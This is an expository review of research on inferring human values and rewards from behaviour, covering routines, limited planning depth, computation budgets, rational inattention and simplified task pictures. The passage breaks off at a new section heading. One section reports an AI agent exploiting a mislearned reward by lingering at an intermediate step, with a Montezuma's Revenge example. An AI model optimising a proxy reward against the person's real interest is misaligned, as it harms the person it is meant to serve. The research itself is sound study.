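A woman always stops at her office before catching a train. She may need to collect her laptop, which makes the office a subgoal. She may know the way to the station only from there, which makes the route a habit. Or she may like seeing her colleagues and value the stop for itself. All three explanations predict the same walk, but each calls for different help: bringing her the laptop, showing her a shorter way, or leaving her alone.

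In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made people's routines visible by having them write small programs to guide a robot around a grid. Participants could define a routine once and use it several times. On one task, 56 people made the robot take the same 22 actions, but with three different programs, used by 50, 3 and 3 people. Someone who saw only the robot's actions could not have told which program produced them.

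The participants also reused routines more than they needed to. On another task, 59 people wrote a program that took 18 steps and used one routine three times, while only one person wrote a program that took 15 steps and used a routine twice. Both programs had 13 instructions. Correa and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each use of a routine makes its next use more likely. But they paid participants for short programs, not short routes, so the three extra steps didn't reduce anyone's pay. People might be less willing to repeat a routine if they had to walk the route themselves.

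Human observers may not be good judges of whether something is a habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reports that people are often unaware of what triggers their habits and tend to explain repeated actions in terms of goals. The paper therefore uses examples from psychological studies and existing datasets that had already identified the behavior as habitual, instead of trying to recognize habits in recordings of daily life. Learners that take human judgment as the standard could learn to infer a purpose behind every routine.

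Behavior can also be explained without routines, by assuming that the person's wants change along the way. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) explain behavior with several reward functions and use a neural network to estimate which one is active at each step. They applied this model to ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 junctions and end points, and found three reward functions that they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. The model predicted new stretches of behavior better than the alternatives they tried. Applied to the taxi driver, it would explain the route as wanting to be at work and then wanting to be at B. None of the alternatives in the mouse test combined a single reward function with a set of routines, so the test can't show whether routines or changing wants explain behavior better.

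A learner that only needs to predict actions doesn't have to choose. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had a language model write short programs that could explain a person's actions, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and used Bayes' rule to weigh them. In a simple building game, the system predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. But the programs don't have to contain rewards, so one that sends the driver to work and then one square west could predict every trip to B without showing whether the driver enjoys the detour.

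### Mistaking a means for an end

The difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means to something else matters more when a system acts on what it has learned. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

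Alice hasn't made a mistake. People judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to, but a common method of learning rewards from comparisons between short sequences of events attributes each choice only to the rewards within the sequences. Marklund and colleagues prove that, as a result, when the comparisons are between single steps and together link all the states, the learned reward of a state is its long-run value plus a constant.

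Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, a waiting state is worth 0, an unpleasant step is worth −1, and a goal is worth a large amount, say 100. Each time the system tries to move from waiting to the unpleasant step, it has a 1% chance of succeeding. From there it can move to the goal, and then it returns to waiting. If it always goes for the goal, it earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward for the unpleasant step is 5, because people value being so close to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying at the unpleasant step earns 5 per step, while always going for the goal earns about 1.03. The system therefore stays at the unpleasant step, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

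This can happen only when the goal is hard to get back to and the system can linger at a step on the way. Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values are themselves hierarchical, and that learners should represent them that way. Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. A single utility function can record that she values both the vaccine and staying well, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx instead writes the value of an outcome o as

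V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the person values in o for itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much they expect o to improve their prospects with respect to another outcome x. If the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and she thinks the shot will cut her risk from 10% to 4%, the shot is worth 6 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

A learner that knows the reasons behind a person's values can predict their attitude to things they have never had to choose about. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably cares about staying healthy. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment, and it depends on the learner finding the right reason. Miriam might have had the shot because her employer required it, or because she gets one every October and no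 longer thinks about why.

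## People who look only a limited distance ahead

Familiar routines let people plan further with the same effort, but nobody can follow every possible future to its end. A chess player looks only a few moves ahead, and someone booking a cheap flight may not think about how to get home from the airport at midnight. If a learner assumes they considered everything, it may conclude that they didn't want things they never thought about.

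*Planning depth* is the number of steps a person considers before acting. A person with a planning depth of h values an action as

Q(s, a, h) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′, h − 1)

where Q is 0 once h reaches 0. This is the perfect planner's formula with a stopping point. After each action, the person looks h steps ahead again from wherever they are.

### Cutting rewards off or shrinking them

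Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 that is one step away or walk on to a reward of R that is five steps away, but can't have both. They take the near one. A learner that assumes they considered the whole route, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, compares 0.9 with 0.9⁵ × R, or 0.59R, and infers that R is less than 1.52. But if the person plans only three steps ahead, the far reward did not affect their choice, and R could be 10.

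A learner that allows for both possibilities can conclude that R is probably above 1.52, which the first learner had ruled out. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that the person plans three steps ahead or considers the whole route, and treats R as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Someone who considers the whole route takes the near reward only if R is in the lowest 15% of that range, while someone who plans three steps ahead always takes it. After seeing the person take the near reward, the learner therefore considers three-step planning about 6.6 times as likely as planning the whole route, and gives a probability of 0.74 that R is above 1.52.

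Discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards, whereas a limited planning depth gives no weight to rewards beyond that depth. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a depth of three steps, rewards at one to five steps have weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0 and 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no discount factor can produce such a pattern, because the powers of a positive number never reach zero.

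A single choice can still fit both explanations. Someone who considers the whole route would also give up a far reward of 10 if their γ were below 0.56. But the explanations make different predictions about other choices:

- If the alternative to the near reward is a reward of 1.5 two steps away, the steep discounter still takes the near one. The person who plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.9 takes the 1.5.
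- If the reward five steps away keeps growing, the discounter eventually walks on to it. The person who plans three steps ahead never does.

A limited planning depth can also make people change their minds, but in the opposite direction from the hyperbolic discounting that tempted Alice into the donut shop. Suppose a person with a planning depth of three is two steps from a reward of 1. A reward of 10 lies two steps further along the same road, but they can collect only one of the rewards. They set out for the smaller reward. After one step the larger one comes into range, and they decide to go for that instead. A hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, may plan to go for the larger reward and then give in to the smaller one.

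### Inferring several discount factors

Researchers have usually represented short-sightedness by a discount factor, and they often choose its value in advance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead infer a separate discount factor for each of several people who share one reward function. The paper gives the example of intensive care doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. A doctor who does so early may put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's condition.

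For each guess at the discount factors, the learner checks whether any reward function would reproduce everyone's behavior. Yao and colleagues prove that with the wrong discount factors there may be no such function, or exactly one, which may be wrong. Observing more people helps because each new person adds an equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown per state.

In three small simulated tasks, each with three people, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination could reproduce the behavior. With just two people in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted the behavior perfectly when combined with some reward function, and about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

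These results depend on knowing exactly how often each person takes each action in each state. Yao and colleagues note that more combinations fit when the learner has to match behavior only approximately. Their other method, for people who always take the best action, put the discount factors in the right order but didn't recover their values. Both methods assume that everyone wants the same thing. If the doctors disagree about how bad it is to put a patient back on a ventilator, the learner could mistake that for a difference in patience.

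### Beyond the last step

The person in the near-and-far example gives no weight to anything more than three steps away. This assumption is often too extreme. A driver who valued nothing beyond the next ten turns would have no reason to set off in the right direction for a destination fifty turns away.

The Google Maps study in the first section deals with this by combining two planners. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, assume that a traveler chooses somewhat randomly for the first few steps and then follows the best route. Finding the best route takes little computation, and including it lets the value of the destination affect the choices at the start. An earlier method by MacGlashan and Littman assumed that all rewards beyond the planning horizon were zero.

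Kim and colleagues report that the method predicted routes at least as well with a horizon of ten steps as with an infinite one. The differences were small. In a test on a set of cities, Barnes and colleagues' method matched drivers' exact routes on 50.3% of trips, against 50.1% for the best version with an infinite horizon and 49.9% for the best version with a horizon of one step. Limiting the horizon mainly saves computation. The modeled driver takes the whole route into account in every version, so these results aren't evidence that drivers think ten steps ahead.

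A learner's inference about a distant reward therefore depends on how much it assumes the person knew. If the person in the example had a rough idea that a reward worth 10 lay further on, they would probably have kept walking. For someone with such a rough idea, taking the near reward is again evidence against a large distant reward, but weaker evidence than if they had planned the whole route.

### Inferring how much a person thinks

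Some problems are hard to solve even when the solution is short. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the walls make the search harder, even though the best path to the orange star is no longer than before. The Boltzmann-rational rule can't explain this change, because the true values of the options are the same in both mazes.

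Jacob and colleagues assume that the person runs an *anytime algorithm*, which improves its answer step by step and can return its current answer whenever it stops. The number of steps is the person's computation budget, b. The learner can't observe b, so it adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, reward, b)

It then looks for the reward function and the probability of each budget that best explain the person's actions. A run of 20 steps also computes the answers for all the smaller budgets, so each budget doesn't need a separate run.

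The table shows how often this learner's predictions were right. In the maze and the color game, the alternative fits a β to each person or group. In chess, it fits a parameter for how readily the player explores unfamiliar moves.

| Task | What the learner predicts | Inferred budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated people | Next move | 44% | 20% |
| Color game, grouped by skill | Color the speaker means | 84.0% | 83.9% |
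| Color game, grouped by difficulty | Color the speaker means | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, grouped by player rating | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The gain was largest in the maze, but the conditions there were also the most favorable. The five simulated people had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and planned exactly as the learner assumed. The alternative was also weak, since randomly guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

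The learner recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the alternative's estimates of β did not differ significantly between budgets. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the learner's remaining errors come from misjudging how much each exit was worth, although some must come from the randomness in the simulated people's choices. To the extent that they are right, the learner estimated how far ahead people looked more accurately than what they wanted.

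In the color game, a speaker describes one of three colors so that a partner can pick it out. Each step of computation is another round of thinking about how the partner will understand the words. The inferred budgets were plausible, with the weakest players taking words literally and stronger ones sometimes thinking about their partner. But a learner that assumed everyone was literal was right about what people meant 83.3% of the time, so inferring the budgets hardly helped.

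In chess, each planning step examines one more position. The inferred planning budgets were higher for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. In MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggests that an assistant could use this kind of model to notice when someone is about to make a mistake and offer a better way. The chess result can't show whether the method helps to infer values, because the learner assumed that everyone wanted to win.

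### Plans that stop partway

People with limited foresight miss rewards and also start plans they can't finish. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) study this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, using a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears.

The modeled person searches for a plan, stops after considering a random number of states, follows the plan as far as it goes and then searches again. They guide the search with a rough estimate of distance that ignores doors, so they may use their only key on the first of two doors and get stuck at the second.

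The learner infers the goal while the person is still moving. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a gem and a partial plan for reaching it. After every move, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit that move. It doesn't have to compute the best action in every state for each gem in advance. In this maze, it needed 3.3 seconds of computation at the start. A standard learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational people took almost an hour without reaching a usable answer.

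Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the standard learner an advantage by giving it a list of the states the person would visit. Halfway through a route, their learner ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 60% for the standard one. Three quarters of the way through, the standard learner did better, with 80% compared with 74% for theirs.

The new learner's inferences were closer to people's than the standard learner's were. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes and judged which gem the mover wanted. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new learner's inferences and at 0.51 with the standard learner's, even with the standard learner's advantage. On one route, the mover turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested that they wanted a gem behind two doors. The standard learner kept rating another gem as more likely, because it treated turning back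 as an ordinary slip.

The learner also worked reasonably well on routes by five real people, without information about how they planned. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in a game where people stacked lettered blocks to spell words. But this dropped to 43% for simulated block stackers with a much cruder sense of how far they were from finishing, so the learner can tolerate only some errors in its model of planning.

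*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake. A person may briefly pursue a garbled version of their goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or may do something they didn't intend, such as dropping a block. When someone stacks "paer", a Boltzmann learner judges "reap" the more likely goal because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does. People judge "pear" more likely, as does the learner that accounts for these mistakes.

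Alanqary and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with the judgments of 18 people in the gem maze and 27 in the block game. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.86, higher overall than those for a Boltzmann learner. The difference was clear when a mover used a key on the first door to the red gem and then had no way through the second. People became confident at once that the mover wanted the red gem, while the Boltzmann learner shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one the mover could still reach.

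The simpler Boltzmann learner is sometimes good enough. In the block game, it matched people well even when the stacker had planned badly, perhaps because the stacker only had to undo one or two moves. In the maze, it did slightly better than the full learner when the mover's only mistakes were unintended steps. Modeling the planning process seems to matter most when a mistake is long or irreversible, as when someone gets locked out.

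People also don't need to recognize a mistake to infer the goal behind it. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether something had gone wrong, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in the block game. But in the block game, they recognized only 20% of unintended actions as unintended.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

A person may look further ahead in some situations than in others, so Kim and colleagues infer a reward function together with a planning depth that can change from moment to moment. They use two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed roads full of traffic within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake other cars.

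For each participant, the learner trains four policies that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. The numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 10 for crossing roads, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for driving, where a step lasts 0.2 seconds. The learner finds the reward function by adversarial training, which trains one part of the system to distinguish the participant's actions from those of the policies, and trains the policies to make this harder.

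The learner then keeps the reward function and policies fixed and fits a small network that decides how much weight each depth gets in each state:

P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

In the road-crossing game, the shallower policies gain weight when a car is close. In the driving game, the deeper ones do.

The inferred depth here is how far ahead a policy adds up actual rewards before relying on an estimate of the value beyond that point. This is a looser meaning of "depth" than in the near-and-far example, because the estimate lets the policy take account of rewards beyond its last step. If these estimates were perfect, the policies would get the same training signal on average at every depth.

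Kim and colleagues tested the learner on episodes it hadn't seen. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's.

| | Crossing roads | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited depth | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth for everyone | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

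Letting the depth vary gave the best predictions of any method that learns a reward function. But plain imitation, which learns directly which action people take in each state, did better in both games. In the driving game, always predicting "do nothing" would match imitation's score of 0.794, because participants did nothing on 79.4% of the test steps.

### Better predictions from a similar reward function

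A method that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily infer their values better. Kim and colleagues compared the reward functions that the new and standard methods inferred for each participant, and found an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing roads and 0.86 for driving.

When Kim and colleagues ran the same method repeatedly, the results didn't agree much more closely than the results of the two different methods. For crossing roads, the correlation between runs was about 0.80 for the new method and 0.85 for the standard one. For driving, it was about 0.87 for the new method and 0.83 for the standard one. The new method predicted actions about nine or ten percentage points better, but its estimates of what people valued differed from the standard method's by little more than two runs of the same method might differ.

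Some of the improvement comes from how the learner weights the depths. It chooses these weights after the reward function is final, so they can't affect the reward function. In one driving run, accuracy was 0.688 with equal weights and 0.720 with weights that varied by state, using the same reward function and the same four policies.

The similarity could mean that the standard method's assumption of unlimited foresight did little harm to the inferred values. But the two methods learn from the same data in much the same way, so they could also share the same errors. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, and Kim and colleagues don't treat the inferred ones as the truth.

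The learned reward function captures a preference that imitation can't. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to the type of place and how close the cars were. The reward function favored stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. This makes sense if participants wanted to get across and waited only because a car was coming. A model trained to imitate them would learn that they usually waited in those six situations without learning that they preferred to move forward.

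The inferred depth is a less reliable measure of an individual, at least in the driving game. Kim and colleagues calculated how much each driver's depth changed when another car was close. This change correlated at only 0.20 on average between training runs on the same data, compared with 0.75 between two runs for crossing roads. A driver who seems to look unusually far ahead in one run may therefore seem ordinary in another.

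Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between this measure and drivers' self-reported tendency to act on impulse, after averaging over three runs and allowing for how well people played. For crossing roads, the correlation was −0.25 and could easily be due to chance. They suggest a more direct test: putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes.

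## People for whom information and attention are costly

Looking only a few steps ahead can be sensible if looking further takes effort. A *resource-rational* person makes the best use of limited time, memory or attention, and some of their apparent mistakes come from saving effort. For example, *Measuring the costs of planning* suggests that people may neglect the distant future because planning gets harder the further ahead they look, which is an alternative explanation to hyperbolic discounting. People should make mistakes that come from saving effort less often when more is at stake. A learner can use this pattern to infer what a person wants, but it must also infer the cost of effort.

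### The cost of departing from a default

The Boltzmann-rational rule follows from a simple assumption about effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a person who starts with a *default policy* p₀(a), which gives the probability of each action if they don't think at all. Thinking lets them move to a better policy p(a), but moving further costs more. They choose p to maximise

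Σ p(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is the average value of their actions. The second is the *divergence* from the default, which is 0 if they stick to it. The logarithm comes from assuming that unlikely outcomes take more effort to bring about and that the effort of successive steps adds up. An outcome with a default probability of 1/4 then takes twice as much effort as one with a probability of 1/2, because it requires two halvings of the probability instead of one.

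At the best policy, the person can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that Q(a) − (1/β) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) is the same for every action, which gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ p₀(a′) exp(βQ(a′))

If the default gives every action the same probability, p₀ cancels out and leaves the Boltzmann-rational rule. Otherwise, the person's choices depend on their habits as well as their values. A person with a very large β still picks the best action, but a person with β = 0 now follows their default instead of choosing uniformly at random. A person never chooses an action with a default probability of 0, however good it is, just as the traveller in Cundy and Filan's example never thinks of borrowing the bicycle.

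A strong default can look like a preference. When a commuter chooses between the bus and the train, the odds of taking the bus are the default odds multiplied by exp(β × (Q of bus − Q of train)). The table gives three explanations for why a commuter takes the bus on 80% of mornings.

| Default share of bus | β × (Q of bus − Q of train) | Bus share now | Bus share if all values double |
|---|---|---|---|
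| 50% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | −0.81 | 80% | 64% |

If a commuter takes the train one morning in five, a learner that assumes an even default concludes that the commuter prefers the bus. But a commuter with a 90% default toward the bus would make the same choices if they preferred the train and made some effort to take it. Observing more mornings under the same conditions can't distinguish these explanations. Raising the stakes can, as the last column shows, provided that β and the default stay the same.

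### Deciding what to find out

Ortega and Braun take the default as given, but Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* derives something similar from what the person knows. Their *rationally inattentive* person isn't sure how good the options are. Before choosing, they decide what to find out, for example by checking a timetable or asking a friend. Reducing their uncertainty has a cost proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask. They then take whichever option looks best.

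The probability that they choose action a, when its actual value is v(a), turns out to be

P(a | v) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(a′) exp(v(a′)/λ)

where λ is the price of information. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with 1/λ in place of β. But P₀(a) is now how often the person picks a on average, which depends on what they expect and on how much information costs. If the options look alike beforehand, P₀ is the same for all of them and the formula becomes the ordinary Boltzmann-rational rule. This person never slips when choosing. They make mistakes because they didn't find out enough.

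A commuter chooses between a train, which is always worth 0.65, and a bus, which is equally likely to be fast and worth 1 or slow and worth 0. At λ = 1, the formula implies that checking the bus's speed isn't worth the effort, so the commuter takes the train every day, even when the bus is fast. A learner that assumes the commuter knows the bus's speed will infer that the commuter prefers the train to a fast bus.

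Now suppose all the values triple, perhaps because the commuter has started a job where punctuality matters more. This affects their choices in the same way as cutting the cost of information to a third. They now find out more, and take the bus on 57% of the days when it is fast and 6% of the days when it is slow.

Limited attention can also distort what a learner infers about how options relate to each other. Suppose a commuter takes the bus half the time, and the company adds a second bus that the commuter knows is exactly as fast. Under the Boltzmann-rational rule, the two buses together would get two thirds of the trips. A rationally inattentive commuter treats them as one option and still takes a bus half the time. *Attentional Complements* shows that people can even appear to want two goods together when each can replace the other.

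Matějka and McKay show how to separate the default from the values when a person faces the same options with different contents. Suppose someone picks the left box twice as often as the right one when both contain a mug. The prizes are the same, so the difference must come from P₀. If they pick the two boxes equally often when the left one contains a pen and the right one a mug, the mug must be worth λ ln 2, or 0.69λ, more than the pen. This works if the person's expectations are the same in every round, and the full result requires at least three options that the person sometimes chooses.

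### Can a cost explain any mistake?

An obvious objection is that we can make any behaviour look optimal by inventing a suitable cost. This is largely true for a single task. If someone missed a better option, we can always suppose that finding it was too much trouble, as long as their choices make sense given what they learned.

But the same costs also have to explain what the person does in other tasks. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) turns this requirement into a test. The test requires knowing how often the person picks each option in each state of the world, such as how often they take the bus when it is fast and when it is slow. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) points out that ordinary records of choices aren't enough, because they don't separate what people want from what they notice.

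The test has two conditions. First, each choice must be the best one given what the person seems to have known at the time. Someone who picks the bus mostly on days when it is slow fails this condition. Second, the person must not be able to do better in total by swapping the attention they give to different tasks.

Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In one task, a correct choice earns 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the person is right two thirds of the time. In another, a correct choice earns 10 in either state, and they are right three quarters of the time. They earn 17.5 on average from the two tasks together. If they swapped how much attention they gave each task, so that the task with more to win got more, they would earn about 17.9 for the same total effort, so no cost of attention can make their behaviour optimal.

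Caplin and Dean prove that some cost function explains the data if and only if the person meets both conditions. The analyst doesn't need to know the person's utilities in advance, because they can test whether any utilities would satisfy the conditions. Suppose someone works out the true state perfectly to get a prize they could have got without checking. Checking must then cost them nothing. If they don't check in a second task where checking would win them the same prize, no combination of preferences and costs explains both choices.

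In one set of experiments, participants judged whether a screen of 100 balls had 49 or 51 red ones. As the prize for a right answer rose from $2 to $30, the share of right answers rose from 62% to 77%. Only one of each participant's 200 questions counted for payment, so the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy were worth 0.15 cents per question at the low prize and 2.25 cents at the high one. If we treat the participants as one person who values money in proportion to its amount, the extra attention must have cost between these two amounts. Intermediate prizes can narrow the range.

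In a second experiment, people could take $23 for certain or choose an option that paid $21 in the first state and $25 in the second. They had little reason to count balls, and only 23% chose the riskier option when it would have paid $25. Caplin and Dean then added a third option that paid $40 in the first state and nothing in the second. This made counting worthwhile, and people who realized they were in the second state could take the $25. In that state, the share choosing the option that paid $21 or $25 rose to 39%. The preference shocks economists usually assume can't explain this, because in those models adding an option can never make an existing one more popular.

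Most people passed the test. The share without a significant violation of the second condition was 83% in the first experiment, 65% in the second and 79% in a third. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also found that people pay more attention when incentives are greater, but the pattern didn't fit the cost function that Matějka and McKay use. The formula they derive from it may therefore be wrong in detail even if people do weigh the cost of attention.

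These tests answer the objection only if the costs of information and attention stay the same across tasks. If analysts can say that the person was tired during the second task, they can again explain any result.

### Separating biased beliefs from inflexible choices

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, extend the idea of a default to beliefs. The person in their model pays for departing from their usual actions, for distorting what they know about the world, and for surprising changes in belief. The learner estimates three quantities:

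- *flexibility*, or how readily the person departs from their default actions
- *optimism*, or how far they lean towards beliefs that promise good results
- *adaptivity*, or how readily they accept surprising changes in their beliefs

In a simulated clinic, half of the patients have a disease. The doctor can order another test, which is right 70% of the time and reduces the doctor's reward by 1, or make a diagnosis, which adds 10 if right and subtracts 36 if wrong. Two positive tests raise the probability of disease to 84%, and three raise it to 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive tests. An optimistic doctor is ready to diagnose after two because they overestimate how much the tests reveal. A doctor with low adaptivity is also ready after two, because they interpret the tests correctly but settle for less evidence.

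A standard IRL learner assumes that both doctors plan perfectly, so it underestimates how much they mind errors. In the true reward function, a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a right one is good. The learner estimates this ratio at 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, each with a margin of about 0.3, so it can't tell the doctors apart. Jarrett and colleagues' learner can, using 1,000 simulated episodes per doctor, but it starts with the true reward function. If it had to infer that too, it would have to allow for the possibility that either doctor cares less about errors.

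Jarrett and colleagues also studied decisions about brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. On a scale where 0 is neutral, they estimated doctors' optimism at 0.26 across all patients, but only 0.0017 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 0.0011 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. The last three values are so close to 0 that the differences between them probably mean little. The estimates also depend on an assumed reward function, in which a scan subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward and becoming more than 90% certain adds 2.5. If doctors value certainty more for older patients, the estimates could wrongly show this as a difference in optimism.

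### Planning in a simplified picture

People also save effort by planning with a *construal*, a simplified picture of the task that leaves some things out. In *value-guided construal*, they choose the one that best balances the quality of the plan against the number of things they have to keep in mind.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver overtaking a car on a highway while a second car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the side. Suppose a safe plan is worth 10, a plan that risks a crash is worth 4, and thinking about each car subtracts 1. Thinking only about the car ahead gives 4 − 1 = 3. Adding the car in the passing lane gives 10 − 2 = 8, and adding the parked car gives 10 − 3 = 7, so the driver ignores the parked car.

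In the model, a picture's value depends on how well the resulting plan would work in the real task. To choose the best picture, the driver would have to know these values before deciding what to leave out, perhaps from experience with similar roads.

A learner that ignores the simplification can infer the wrong reward. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach through an unlocked building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food place, and a standard learner concludes that she prefers it.

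Rane and colleagues' learner uses Bayes' rule to infer both the reward function and the transition probabilities that the person used when planning. They also give an upper limit on how much the policies estimated by the two kinds of learner can differ in value, γR_max/(1 − γ)² times D, where R_max is the size of the largest reward and D measures the biggest difference between the true transition probabilities and the person's. The limit grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the person takes an open door for a locked one, D is 2, and with γ = 0.9 the limit is 180 times R_max. But the discounted rewards always add up to between −10 and 10 times R_max, so no two policies can differ by more than 20 times R_max anyway. The limit is therefore no help in this case, and the evidence that the error matters comes from simulations.

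In these simulations, a person walks through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. They prefer pink but don't notice that some blocks have openings. In one maze they can reach the pink goal anyway, so they go there. In the other two they can't see a way to it, so they go to the yellow one. The standard learner confidently infers that they prefer yellow, because they chose it twice. The joint learner correctly infers that they prefer pink. The trip to the pink goal is the most informative for the joint learner, because that was the only time the person thought they had a choice.

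Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier cases. Participants' answers correlated more strongly with the joint learner's (0.970) than with the standard learner's (0.757). But these correlations come from only four cases, and the instructions had told participants that walkers might not notice the openings. The experiment shows that people can make this inference when told of the possibility, but they might not think of it themselves.

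### Inferring what a driver ignores

Banerjee and colleagues try to infer what a person tends to overlook. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may habitually ignore ice, even where it matters. In their model, the probability that a driver uses a picture C is proportional to the exponential of the picture's value plus a bias, which can favor or disfavor each kind of object. Because the driver's picture is unobserved, the learner sums over the possible pictures, as with unseen routines and computation budgets.

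The first test of this method used 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 layouts. The learner recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but did worse on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so drivers notice the parked cars that matter almost regardless of their bias. When ignoring something would bring a large penalty, the bias has little effect on behaviour, so the learner has little evidence from which to infer it.

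They then gave a standard learner the true reward function and 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. The learner could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor, but its best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly avoided the second and sometimes missed the goal. A learner that could assign a separate reward to every action in every square would have matched the driver's average choices more closely. But it would have represented a habit of overlooking ice as a liking for particular squares, which would be no use on another road.

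The largest test used ten scenes from recordings of real traffic, in which a simulated driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. Each driver paid attention to only one other vehicle per trip, which kept the problem manageable. The learner inferred three biases that affected which vehicles drivers noticed, depending on how the vehicles were moving. It recovered these biases reliably for 215 simulated drivers, using 80 trips from each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver.

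In all of these tests, the learner was given the drivers' goals, and the simulated drivers chose what to notice exactly as the method assumes. They also kept the same picture of the road for the whole trip, but a real driver might notice the ice when halfway across it. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

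## People who reason only a few steps about one another

Most of the models so far describe a person planning in a world with no other planners. But the best moment to merge onto a busy road depends on what the other drivers will do, which depends on what they expect the merging driver to do. People reason only a few steps along such a chain of expectations, and a learner that gets the number of steps wrong can also be wrong about what they want.

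### Guessing two thirds of the average

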